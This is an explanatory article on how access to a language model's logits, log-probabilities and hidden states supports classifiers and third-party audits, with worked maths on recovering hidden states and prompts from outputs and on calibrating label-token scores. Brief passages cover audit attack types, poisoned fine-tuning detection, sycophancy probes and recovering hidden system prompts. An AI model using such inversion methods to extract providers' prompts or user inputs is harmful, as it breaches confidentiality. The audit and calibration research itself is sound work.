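# What access to language-model logits and hidden states enables for classification and auditing

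## What can an outsider see at each level of access to a language model?

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next word, or part of a word, in a text. A chatbot writes its answers by running such a program repeatedly, adding one piece of text each time. At each step, the model computes many intermediate values and then a score for every piece it could add next. Most users see only the finished text. Some providers also return a few of the scores, and some developers publish the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone with the hardware can inspect the whole computation. Researchers usually call these levels of access black-box, grey-box and white-box.

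The level of access matters to people who build classifiers and to people who audit models. A classifier sorts inputs into classes. Companies use classifiers to enforce policies, for example to detect toxic content or filter for age-appropriate material (*Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions*, 2024). Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define AI audits as structured evaluations of how well models and methods meet specific requirements, meant to identify risks and improve transparency. Auditors usually work outside the company that made the model.

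### From the prompt to the answer

Suppose a moderator pastes a comment into a language model and asks, "Is this comment toxic? Yes or No." The sizes below are for gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download, and come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of gpt-oss has 201,088 tokens. OpenAI has published the tokenizer, so an outsider can repeat this step exactly. The outsider may still not know the full input. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) explains that providers generally add a system prompt (standing instructions about the model's role and tone) silently before the user's text.

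The model then turns each token into a list of 2,880 numbers, its hidden state, and passes these lists through 36 layers. A layer adds to the hidden state and does not replace it. A course page from Northeastern University writes the first layer as

x₁ = x₀ + attention(x₀) + MLP(x₀)

where the attention part brings in information from other tokens in the prompt and the MLP, a small neural network, works on each token's list separately. With a prompt of 50 tokens, the 36 layers produce about 5.2 million numbers before the model has a single score for "Yes" or "No".

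Only 2,880 of those numbers feed directly into the next token. They are the last-layer hidden state at the final position in the prompt, h. The model multiplies h by a large matrix U, the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

u = U h

The result u is a list of 201,088 logits, one raw score per token, and is about seventy times as long as the hidden state it is computed from. In Qwen3.5-4B, the ratio is 97, with a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens and a hidden state of 2,560 numbers, according to *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026).

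Logits can be any real numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", and softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The logarithm of a token's probability is its log-probability, the form in which APIs (the interfaces through which programs query a model) tend to return it.

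Finally, the system picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Random sampling draws a token according to the probabilities, which providers usually adjust with a temperature, a number that divides every logit before the softmax. In the four-word example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and 0.1 raises it to 0.95. The system then adds the chosen token to the prompt and repeats the computation.

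The moderator who has only the text sees a one-word answer. Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.3 and "No" 0.6, with the remaining 0.1 spread over other tokens. Under greedy decoding the answer is "No", just as it would be if "No" had a probability of 0.99. Someone with the logits for "Yes" and "No" can apply the softmax to those two alone and get a toxicity score of one third, which they can compare with other comments' scores or with a threshold they choose. *Inducing Group Fairness* builds its prompt-based classifier this way. For its second kind of classifier, it fits a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on a training set to predict each comment's human label from the last-layer hidden state instead of the logits. Both classifiers use pre-sampling signals, which are values the model computes before it draws a token.

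A text-only user can recover some of the missing information by asking the same question many times, if the system samples rather than decoding greedily. One hundred "Yes" or "No" answers estimate a score of one third with a standard error of about five percentage points. Rare outputs are much harder to measure this way. If the model gives an answer a probability of one in a thousand, there is a 37% chance that a thousand repetitions will never produce it, whereas a user with the full list of probabilities can read that probability from a single query.

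Many current models, including gpt-oss, write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The relevant scores for "Yes" and "No" are then those at the position where the answer begins, perhaps hundreds of tokens later, and they depend on the reasoning the model happened to sample.

### The levels of access

Casper and colleagues took their three main terms for levels of access, black-box, grey-box and white-box, from the literature on security and software testing. With black-box access, a person can design inputs, query the system and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds limited information about the inner workings, such as input embeddings (the lists of numbers that first represent the tokens), inner neuron activations or sampling probabilities. They stress that grey-box access comes in many degrees. White-box access covers everything, including weights, activations, gradients and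 the ability to fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on new data. A gradient measures how much a small change to each number in the computation would change some quantity, such as the score for "Yes".

Applied to the moderator's question, the definitions come out roughly as follows.

| Step | Size in gpt-oss-120b | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | about 50 tokens | own text only | own text only | own text; system prompt if the user runs the model |
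| Hidden states, all layers | about 5.2 million numbers | no | rarely | yes |
| Last-layer hidden state, final position | 2,880 numbers | no | sometimes | yes |
| Logits or log-probabilities | 201,088 numbers | no | often only the top few | yes |
| Sampled token | 1 token | yes | yes | yes |

Casper and colleagues add two terms of their own. *De facto white-box* access lets auditors run any process they like on the model, including computing gradients and fine-tuning, but only indirectly, so that they cannot copy the parameters. For example, an auditor might send code to the developer's server and get the results back. They class this as a very light shade of grey-box access. *Outside-the-box* access covers information about the model's history and use: source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the findings of the developer's internal tests. An auditor can have a lot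 of outside-the-box access and no access to the model's computation, or the reverse.

They then list in a table which techniques each level permits. Most rows are about attacks, meaning inputs or interventions designed to make a system fail.

| Technique | Black-box | Grey-box | De facto white-box | White-box | Outside-the-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test sets; manual, transfer-based and gradient-free attacks | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
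| Attacks guided by sampling probabilities | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Gradient-based and hybrid attacks | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Latent-space attacks; mechanistic interpretability | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Fine-tuning | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Evaluating methods and data; targeting complementary tests; using source code | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Copying the parameters | no | no | no | yes | no |

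In a transfer-based attack, the attacker finds an input that breaks an open model and then tries it on a closed one. A latent-space attack alters the hidden states directly, without changing the text. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what a model's internal computations do.

De facto white-box access differs from full white-box access only in the table's last row, so a developer worried about theft could in principle keep the weights in-house and still allow every test in the table. Grey-box access adds only one row to black-box access, but Casper and colleagues note in their caption that they single out sampling probabilities as a common example of grey-box access. An auditor who can read hidden states can do more than that column suggests. Their example is an audit for sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user's views. If no classifier could tell from the model's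 internal representations whether the user had come across as conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against political sycophancy than any collection of inoffensive replies. This test requires access to hidden states, but not gradients or changes to the model.

### Reading, writing and partial lists

The three-level scheme treats reading a signal and changing it as one ability, but an interface can allow one without the other. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* documents a setting called logit bias. The user specifies a token and a number between −100 and 100, and the system adds that number to the token's logit before sampling. Values near 1 or −1 slightly change the token's probability, while 100 effectively forces the token and −100 effectively bans it. The moderator could use this setting to restrict the answer to "Yes" or "No" without seeing the logits.

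Some kinds of access also let an outsider change a model's hidden states or weights. Someone who can change the hidden states while the model runs can add or subtract a steering vector, which is a direction in hidden-state space that represents a concept. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and a provider can sell it through an API without showing customers the weights. Casper and colleagues give OpenAI's GPT-3.5 as an example. A provider could also return the last-layer hidden state for every query without allowing any changes. Customers could then train a probe (a small classifier that takes hidden states as input), but they could not steer the model.

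A full next-token distribution for gpt-oss has 201,088 entries, but many APIs return only the top *k* tokens, and OpenAI limits *k* to 20. A short list is usually enough for the toxicity question, since "Yes" and "No" should be near the top. If "Yes" is missing, the moderator learns only that its probability is lower than that of the last token on the list.

A short token list limits some methods more than others. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares a fine-tuned model with the original by finding which tokens have moved up in the ranking. It needs only the ranking, so it works equally well with logits or log-probabilities, but it works less well when an API returns five tokens per model and the two lists barely overlap. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether a document was in a model's training data, and some of its features need the full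 distribution or summary statistics computed from it.

That framework also requires the auditor to be able to supply a document and get back the probability of each token in it. An API may return log-probabilities only for tokens the model itself has generated. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) encountered this limit with closed models. The exact version of its audit scores text that the auditor chooses, so for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini the researchers used a weaker substitute. They asked a yes-or-no question and took the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" at the first generated token. Other closed models they tried either rejected the request for log-probabilities or returned nothing usable.

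### The same label for different signals

Researchers disagree about what black-box, grey-box and white-box mean, especially for log-probabilities, which different papers place in all three categories. *Inducing Group Fairness* describes access to logits or last-layer activations as grey-box. *Diff Mining* and the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) put output-layer logits in the same category. But *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026), which presents a method for detecting whether a model's fine-tuning data has been poisoned, calls its setting black-box although the auditor can obtain full next-token distributions. (In the experiments, the top five tokens were enough for the stage that uses these distributions.) The training-data framework and the provenance audit also classify access to token probabilities as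 black-box. Two papers on uncertainty estimation, *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (2025) and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), classify methods that need only token probabilities as white-box.

Researchers probably use "black-box" differently because they draw the box in different places. A log-probability returned by an API is an output if the box is the provider's server, but it is internal if the box ends at the sampled text, because the model computes it before drawing a token. Neither choice is wrong, but a reader can't tell from the word "black-box" which boundary a researcher means.

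Definitions of these access levels also differ on matters other than log-probabilities. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) covers investigations after something has gone wrong. Its grey-box investigator has deployment logs, prompts and records of tool use but nothing from inside the model. Its white-box investigator has the training data as well as the weights, whereas Casper and colleagues count training data as outside-the-box. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call their labels a coarse shorthand, since a real investigator may have the logs but not the system prompt, or the weights but not the training data.

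Casper and colleagues do not define grey-box access fully consistently. Their text lists inner neuron activations among what a grey-box user may see, but their table excludes latent-space attacks and mechanistic interpretability from grey-box access, and these are the two techniques it groups under weights and activations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), which proposes access levels for official evaluations and has Casper among its authors, defines the levels differently. Its table places logits, activations and fine-tuning on custom data under grey-box access. White-box access means being able to view *and change* the model's internal states, and to fine-tune with a custom loss function (the quantity that training minimises). This is closer to the distinction between reading and writing, but it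 still classes fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box, though that is plainly a way of writing.

Labels such as "black-box" can cover different levels of access, so it is safer to check which signals the researchers had. They may have seen text alone or also log-probabilities, for some number of tokens, and they may have been able to score text of their own choosing. If they had hidden states, it matters which layers these came from and whether the researchers could alter them. Someone else needs these details to know whether they can repeat the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that most current third-party evaluations have black-box access, which it defines as observing outputs without inspecting weights, activations or intermediate computations. Sun and colleagues also call their Localize-and-Detect method black-box, but a black-box evaluator whose interface returns only text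 could not run its first stage as they describe it.

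## How much of the hidden state can be read from the logits?

With enough log-probabilities, a user who knows the unembedding matrix can work out the last-layer hidden state exactly. Without the matrix, the user can still work it out up to a fixed linear change of coordinates, which is good enough for training a linear classifier. For gpt-oss-120b, 2,881 of the 201,088 log-probabilities are enough. Twenty log-probabilities, or sampled text alone, give far less information about the hidden state.

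### From log-probabilities back to the hidden state

Papers on this subject usually write the last step of the computation, u = U h above, as

z = W h

where the hidden state h has d numbers, z has V logits and W is the unembedding matrix. The logit of token i is the dot product of h with row i of W, written wᵢ·h: multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results.

To get log-probabilities, the softmax subtracts one constant from every logit:

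log pᵢ = wᵢ·h − c, where c = log Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·h)

The constant c varies from prompt to prompt, but within one prompt it is the same for all tokens. Subtracting the log-probability of a reference token r therefore removes it:

log pᵢ − log pᵣ = (wᵢ − wᵣ)·h

The right-hand side is linear in h, so one reference token and d others give d linear equations in the d unknown entries of h. In matrix form, these are y = A h, where y lists the differences and the rows of A are the vectors wᵢ − wᵣ. If the rows are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, A is invertible and h = A⁻¹y.

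Anyone can download W for gpt-oss, but A is unknown for a closed model. If the user asks for the same d + 1 tokens every time, A is still the same for every prompt, so y is the hidden state in unknown coordinates. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* and use it to compress a model's outputs without loss.

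The unfamiliar coordinates don't limit what a linear classifier can compute. A probe on h computes a score a·h + b, where a is a list of weights and b is a constant. Substituting h = A⁻¹y gives a weighted sum of the numbers in y, plus the same b. So every linear classifier on the last-layer hidden state has an exact equivalent on log-probabilities, and the user can find it by fitting to labelled examples, without knowing A. In practice the two fits can differ a little, because most software penalises large weights when it fits a logistic regression, and the size of the weights depends on the coordinates.

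The model computes all V logits from h, so the full list contains nothing about the prompt that h does not. In a table of logits with one row per prompt, at most d rows are linearly independent. For log-probabilities the maximum is d + 1, according to *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026). *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) described this limit as a weakness of language models, since a small hidden state can't produce every possible set of next-token distributions. *Lost in Backpropagation* points out that the limit does not restrict which token can have the highest probability, so greedy decoding is in theory unaffected. The limit also means that once someone has collected d linearly independent full outputs from a model, about d values from any new output determine the rest (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, 2024).

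### A model with four tokens

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden state h of two numbers, and that h = (2, −1) for some prompt.

| Token | Row of W | Logit | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.644 | −0.440 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | −1 | 0.032 | −3.440 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.237 | −1.440 |
| 4 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.087 | −2.440 |

A user who sees only the last column and knows W can recover the hidden state by subtracting token 4's entry from the others. Token 4's row of W is all zeros, so the difference for token 1 is the first hidden number, −0.440 + 2.440 = 2, and the difference for token 2 is the second, −3.440 + 2.440 = −1. Token 3 adds no information, because its difference of 1 is the sum of the other two.

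Suppose the user doesn't know W and chooses tokens 1 and 3, again with token 4 as the reference. They get y = (2, 1) instead of (2, −1). A classifier that answers "toxic" when the second hidden number is positive can be replaced by one that answers "toxic" when the second number in y is larger than the first, and the two make the same decision for every prompt.

Much less survives when a classifier uses only two label tokens. Let token 1 mean "Yes" and token 3 mean "No". The difference between their log-probabilities is

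(w₁ − w₃)·h = (0, −1)·h = 1

so "Yes" is e ≈ 2.72 times as probable as "No", and the score after rescaling the two to sum to one is 0.73. If the hidden state were (−3, −1) instead, the logits would be −3, −1, −4 and 0. The difference between tokens 1 and 3 would still be 1 and the score still 0.73. Whatever the first hidden number encodes, perhaps the dialect of the comment, the label odds do not depend on it.

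A label-token score is thus a linear classifier on h whose weights, w₁ − w₃, come from the model's training and not from the user's data. In gpt-oss, h has 2,880 dimensions, and the score measures it along only one direction.

Before rescaling, the two probabilities are 0.64 and 0.24 for the first hidden state but only 0.035 and 0.013 for the second, where tokens 2 and 4 have most of the probability. This difference comes from the constant c. In the four-token model, someone who knows W could use this extra information to solve for the missing number, but in a real model it adds only one equation for thousands of unknowns.

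### Where the exact link breaks

Nearly all current models normalise the hidden state just before they multiply it by W. The h in the derivation is the state after normalisation, though "last-layer hidden state" can mean the state before or after it. The most common method divides the state by its root-mean-square size, which gives every state almost the same length. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, describe the normalised states as points on a sphere, which W stretches and rotates into an ellipse. This normalisation keeps the state's direction but removes its original length, except for a faint trace left by a small constant that models add to avoid dividing by zero. A probe trained on the state before normalisation may therefore have no exact equivalent on log-probabilities.

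Many models also multiply each normalised number by a learned scale, which can be treated as part of W. Some add bias terms, which shift each log-probability difference by a fixed amount that a classifier's constant b can absorb.

Rounding causes larger errors, especially when two tokens have nearly the same row in W. Suppose the reference row is (0, 0) and the other two are (1, 0) and (1, 0.01). The second hidden number is then 100 times the difference between the other two tokens' log-probabilities, so an error of 0.001 in one of them becomes an error of 0.1 in the hidden state. Nazir and colleagues found that their method worked better with d + 100 randomly chosen tokens than with the first d in the vocabulary, probably because some of the first d had almost linearly dependent rows. An API can also add noise. Finlayson and colleagues (2024) report that OpenAI's API could return different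 values for identical queries, possibly because copies of the model ran on different hardware.

Logit capping makes the difference between two log-probabilities a nonlinear function of h. Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, replaces each logit z with 30·tanh(z/30), which keeps it between −30 and 30. Logits of 10 and 0 then differ by 9.6, but logits of 30 and 20 differ by only 5.4. Someone who knows W can still undo the cap by treating c as one more unknown and using a few extra tokens. Without W, there is no longer a guarantee that a linear classifier will carry over. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) found that, on tasks with two labels, predictions that treat the step from hidden state to label scores as linear were off by a median of 28% for Gemma 2, compared with 2.1–5.6% for models without a cap. Removing the cap eliminated most of that difference, but not all of it.

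### What a list of twenty leaves out

An API that returns 20 log-probabilities gives 19 differences. For a hidden state of 2,880 numbers, that leaves 2,861 dimensions undetermined. The upper limit on every unlisted token's probability rules out some hidden states without singling one out. To make matters worse, the twenty tokens change from prompt to prompt, so a classifier does not get the same 19 differences each time. (Where an API allows logit bias, users can pull other tokens into the list, at the price of many more queries.)

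Counting dimensions doesn't show how much information about a particular property is lost. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) measured this in *What do your logits know?*, using three models that take images as well as text. They showed each model a scene of simple objects and asked for a one-word answer to a question such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" They then trained linear probes to predict facts about the scene from hidden states or from logits at the first generated token. The results below are for Qwen3-VL-8B.

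| Signal | Colour of the object asked about (accuracy) | Its size (accuracy) | Number of other objects (average error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance or baseline | 0.12 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| "Yes" and "No" logits | 0.14 | 0.56 | 1.78 |
| About 35 logits, same tokens each time | 0.84 | 0.73 | 1.51 |
| The same 35 tokens, but only values in the top 20 visible | 0.37 | 0.63 | 1.67 |
| Over 500 logits, same tokens each time | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
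| The same 500 tokens, but only values in the top 20 visible | 0.48 | 0.67 | 1.55 |
| Hidden state, best layer | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.60 |

About 35 well-chosen logits reveal the colour almost as well as the whole hidden state does. When Fedzechkina and colleagues hid every value outside the top 20 and filled the gaps with the lowest visible one, accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.37, mostly because the tokens in the top 20 vary from one query to the next. Recovering the number of other objects in the scene, which is irrelevant to the question, takes hundreds of logits. A top-20 list was still better than chance for several facts that the question didn't mention. In two tasks that they examined more closely, 100 queries were enough to train a probe that beat chance.

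### What sampling costs

When a text-only user estimates a token's probability p by counting n independent samples, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For rare tokens, this error is small in absolute terms but large relative to p, and the relative error determines the error in log p.

| True probability | Standard error with 10,000 samples | Relative to p | Samples needed for a 10% relative error |
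|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 1% | 100 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 10% | 9,900 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 100% | about 1 million |

In the four-token model, 10,000 samples would recover the hidden state fairly accurately, as roughly (2 ± 0.04, −1 ± 0.07). A real model would need far more. Recovering h for gpt-oss takes 2,881 tokens, and since probabilities sum to one, the rarest of these can't have a probability above 1 in 2,881. Even if all of them were exactly that probable, getting the error on each down to 10% would take 288,000 samples for a single prompt. Real distributions are far more uneven, so they would need more samples still, and many systems remove the least probable tokens before sampling, so those tokens would never appear.

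### Earlier layers and other positions

Everything so far concerns the hidden state at the last layer and last position. Other hidden states affect the answer only through what attention and later layers carry forward. In the toxicity example, a state in the middle of the comment might contain a clear sign of the writer's dialect, while a simple classifier could find little or no sign of it in the state at the end, where the model is about to write "Yes" or "No".

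Mathematically, though, the final hidden state loses no information about the prompt. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost surely give different hidden states at the last position. They argue that a hidden state varies smoothly with the model's weights, so the weights that give two different prompts the same state form a set with zero volume. Random initialisation has zero probability of landing in that set, and they show that gradient descent doesn't move the weights into it. They also compared the states of 100,000 prompts in pairs, about five billion comparisons per model, and found no two the same. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the proof from hidden states to full next-token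 distributions. In theory, one complete distribution is therefore enough to identify the entire prompt, including a system prompt the user has never seen.

The theorem assumes numbers with unlimited precision. At 16 bits each, the 2,880 numbers in gpt-oss's last state can take at most 2⁴⁶⁰⁸⁰ different values. There are more possible prompts than that at lengths above about 2,600 tokens, so some of them must share a state, although most of these possible prompts are gibberish that nobody will type. A more practical problem is that even when two prompts produce different states, there may be no good way to recover the text from them.

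How well people can recover a prompt from hidden states depends on how many positions they see. SIPIT, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues, needs the model's weights and the hidden states at every position in one layer. The first state depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries tokens until one reproduces that state, then moves on to the second position. It recovered every token of 100 prompts given to GPT-2 Small, an early open model, averaging 28 seconds per prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues leave open how to recover the prompt efficiently from the final state alone. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, also used GPT-2's last-layer states at all positions, but searched in the continuous space of embeddings and chose tokens only at the end. They recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly, and 97.5% when they considered more candidate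 tokens.

Prompt recovery is less complete from log-probabilities alone. Nazir and colleagues trained a second model to guess a hidden prompt from the compressed outputs of Llama 2 Chat. It got 24% of prompts exactly right from the output for one generated token and 51% from the outputs for 64 tokens. The researchers suggest that some parts of a prompt may not become apparent in the outputs until later in the answer, which fits the idea that any one position offers only part of the prompt in usable form. The success rate also depended on the kind of prompt. It was 60% for requests to write code and 13% for a set of more varied conversations.

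In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) measured which directions in a middle-layer state most affect next-token prediction when the state changes slightly. In Mistral-7B, whose hidden state has 4,096 numbers, 128 directions accounted for more than 99% of the measured effect. Differences between prompts were not concentrated in those directions, so two prompts can have clearly different middle-layer states while much of the difference barely affects the next token. The other directions still matter, since keeping only the 128 and deleting the rest ruined the model's predictions. The estimate used only 200 examples, and the 128 directions changed when Bell repeated the calculation on each half of the data.

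### Can models with the same outputs differ inside?

An outsider who knows a model's outputs perfectly still can't fully determine its hidden states. If a developer doubled the first number in every hidden state and halved the first number in every row of W, all the logits would stay the same. More generally, for any invertible matrix M, replacing h with M h and W with W M⁻¹ leaves the logits unchanged. The replacement can change distances and angles between hidden states, so an outsider can't tell from the outputs whether two comments have similar hidden states. It doesn't affect whether a linear classifier can separate two groups of comments.

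*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) shows when linear changes like this are the only ones possible. If two models have hidden states of the same size and give the same next-token probabilities for every input, their hidden states can differ only by a linear change, provided one of the models meets a condition called diversity. Diversity means that both the model's hidden states and the differences between rows of W extend in all d directions. Without diversity, only the part of the hidden state that affects the output must match up to a linear map. In the four-token model, for example, one could add a third hidden number and a zero at the end of each row of W, and that number could then take any value without changing the logits.

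The last layer of a language model probably loses little of the hidden state when it computes the logits. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues found that the outputs of open models varied in about as many independent directions as there were numbers in the hidden state.

Marconato and colleagues then show that certain properties hold either in all models with the same output distribution or in none. One is a form of linear probing. Suppose a text is followed by the question "Is the text written in English?" A linear classifier on the hidden state of the text alone may reproduce the probabilities of "yes" and "no" that the model gives after the question. If a classifier can do this in one model using only the part of the hidden state that affects the output, then a linear classifier can do it in every model with the same output distribution.

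These results require exactly equal probabilities, which nobody can establish from rounded values on a finite set of prompts. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) shows that nearly equal probabilities are not enough by constructing two models with very close output distributions but highly dissimilar hidden states, related by a non-linear transformation. For earlier layers, *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) proves a weaker guarantee that representations nearly match up to rigid transformations such as rotations. How closely they match depends on how strongly the layers between them and the output stretch or compress distances, which an outsider with only the logits can't measure.

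## How well do the probabilities of label tokens classify?

A user with no training data can turn the probabilities of a few label tokens into a classifier that ranks inputs fairly well. The scores are less reliable as probabilities, and a threshold of 0.5 is often a poor choice. Much of the error can come from a constant preference for one label, and a few dozen unlabelled examples are sometimes enough to correct it. When models reason before answering, their scores cluster near 0 and 1, even when the answer is wrong.

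### From two probabilities to a decision

Suppose the log-probabilities of the label tokens for the moderator's toxicity question correspond to probabilities of 0.30 for "Yes" and 0.10 for "No". Rescaling the two to sum to one gives "Yes" a score of 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. The moderator treats every comment whose "Yes" score is above a chosen threshold as toxic.

*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) has models rate their own answers as 1 or 0. When the list of the top 20 tokens leaves out one of these labels, the paper uses the one that does appear.

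A moderator who sees only "Yes" or "No" has to accept the model's mix of false alarms and misses. With a score, the moderator can raise the threshold to 0.9 and remove fewer harmless comments, but miss more toxic ones. They can also review the highest-scoring comments first, or have the classifier abstain when it is uncertain and leave those comments to a person. Some fairness corrections also rely on adjustable thresholds.

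The ROC curve plots the share of toxic comments caught against the share of harmless ones flagged at every threshold. The area under it, the ROC AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so it depends only on the order of the scores. If two toxic comments score 0.75 and 0.40 and two harmless ones score 0.55 and 0.20, the toxic comment scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5.

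Research on confidence also uses AUC to measure how often a correct prediction gets a higher confidence than a wrong one (the correctness AUC). Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, measured it for eleven open models on five datasets with between 3 and 151 labels. Methods that scored the labels by their token probabilities averaged 0.74–0.77, compared with 0.57–0.66 for methods that used only the text. The choice of method rarely affected accuracy significantly, so the probabilities were mainly useful for showing which answers to trust.

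Labels longer than one token are harder to score. One of the datasets has the labels "very positive" and "very negative", which share their first token. The probability of the whole label is a product:

P(very positive) = P(very) × P(positive | very)

An API that returns log-probabilities only for text the model has generated won't give the second factor unless the model writes "very". Replacing each label with a single letter avoids this problem, but it lowered accuracy by three to six points on average in Cook and Song's experiments. For users who can score any text, Cook and Song found that they could keep the full labels and score only the tokens where the labels diverge. This worked about as well as scoring every token and cut the number of decoding steps by 88–96% on the three largest label sets.

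### Correcting a preference for one label

In the example, 0.60 of the probability is on tokens other than "Yes" and "No". Some of these tokens may mean the same thing as a label. Suppose lower-case "yes" has 0.05 and "no" has 0.15. Adding these to the label probabilities gives 0.35 for "Yes" and 0.25 for "No", and the score falls from 0.75 to 0.58.

A user can add up spelling variants but can't list every synonym. *Surface Form Competition* (2021) proposes a different remedy, which is to divide an answer's probability by the probability it has after a short generic prompt from the same domain:

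P(answer | input) / P(answer | generic prompt)

This measures how much the input raises the probability of the answer, so an answer no longer loses merely because its wording is rare.

Models also give some labels higher probability for reasons unrelated to the input. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) tested GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, with a few solved examples in each prompt. GPT-3 gave higher probability to labels that were frequent in the prompt or appeared near its end, and to words that were common in its training data. On a topic dataset with equally sized classes, it predicted "book" eleven times as often as "artist". Reordering four examples in a sentiment prompt could move accuracy from 54% to 93%.

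Their correction starts by replacing the real input with a content-free one, such as "N/A". A sentiment classifier should favor neither label for "N/A", but with one prompt GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%. They then divided each label's probability for the real input by its average probability over three content-free inputs. This is nearly the same calculation as in *Surface Form Competition*.

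Suppose "N/A" gets a toxicity score of 0.60. The correction is easiest to follow with odds, meaning the probability of "Yes" divided by that of "No":

| | Score for "Yes" | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| The comment | 0.75 | 3 |
| Content-free input | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| Corrected score | 0.67 | 3 / 1.5 = 2 |

With two labels, this correction is the same as moving the threshold. A corrected score is above 0.5 exactly when the raw score is above 0.60. The comments stay in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change. In one of the GPT-3 examples, a threshold of 0.68 instead of 0.5 would have given 94% accuracy.

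The method raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points in 2021, but it has done worse on some newer models and harder tasks. *Debiasing the Fine-Grained Classification Task in LLMs with Bias-Aware PEFT* (Zhao, Yang and Chen, 2025) tested it on five models and five datasets of emotions, hate speech and graded sentiment. It lowered the score in 17 of the 25 combinations of model and dataset. On the hate-speech data, Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 56 to 22. A model's output for "N/A" may be a poor guide to how it treats real inputs. A constant correction also cannot fix labels whose logits barely depend on the text. For example, Gemma 2 9B's logits for "anticipation" and "trust" were nearly the same whether or not the text expressed them.

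Other methods estimate the preference from real inputs. When the labels are letters, as in a multiple-choice test, a user can shuffle the answers among the letters and see which letters the model picks regardless of content. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, found such preferences across 20 models. They estimated the preferences by shuffling the answers to a small number of questions, then corrected for them in the models' predictions on the rest.

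Yan, Wang and Pan (2026) report a more extreme case in *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*. They gave Qwen3.5-9B 1,000 logic problems with the labels "true", "false" and "unknown" in equal numbers, and scored each label by its log-probability. "Unknown" scored highest on 999 problems. They then added a separate constant to each label's score, choosing the constants on other, unlabelled problems so that the model predicted each label about equally often. For one problem whose correct label was "true", the numbers were as follows.

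| | "True" | "Unknown" | "False" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before correction | −5.89 | −3.49 | −6.18 |
| Constant added | 3.25 | 0 | 1.55 |
| Score after correction | −2.64 | −3.49 | −4.63 |

Accuracy rose from 33% to 60%, with 371 wrong answers becoming right and 102 right ones becoming wrong. Across the Qwen3.5 models, as few as 25 unlabelled examples were enough to recover 9 to 34 points. The raw scores therefore contained a lot of information about individual problems, even though the labels originally chosen from them were no more accurate than guessing. They did not contain everything, since a classifier trained on the hidden state reached 83%. To pick a good constant, the user has to know roughly how common each label is. A moderator who assumes that half of all comments are toxic, when the true figure is 2%, will pick a bad one.

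### Making the score a probability

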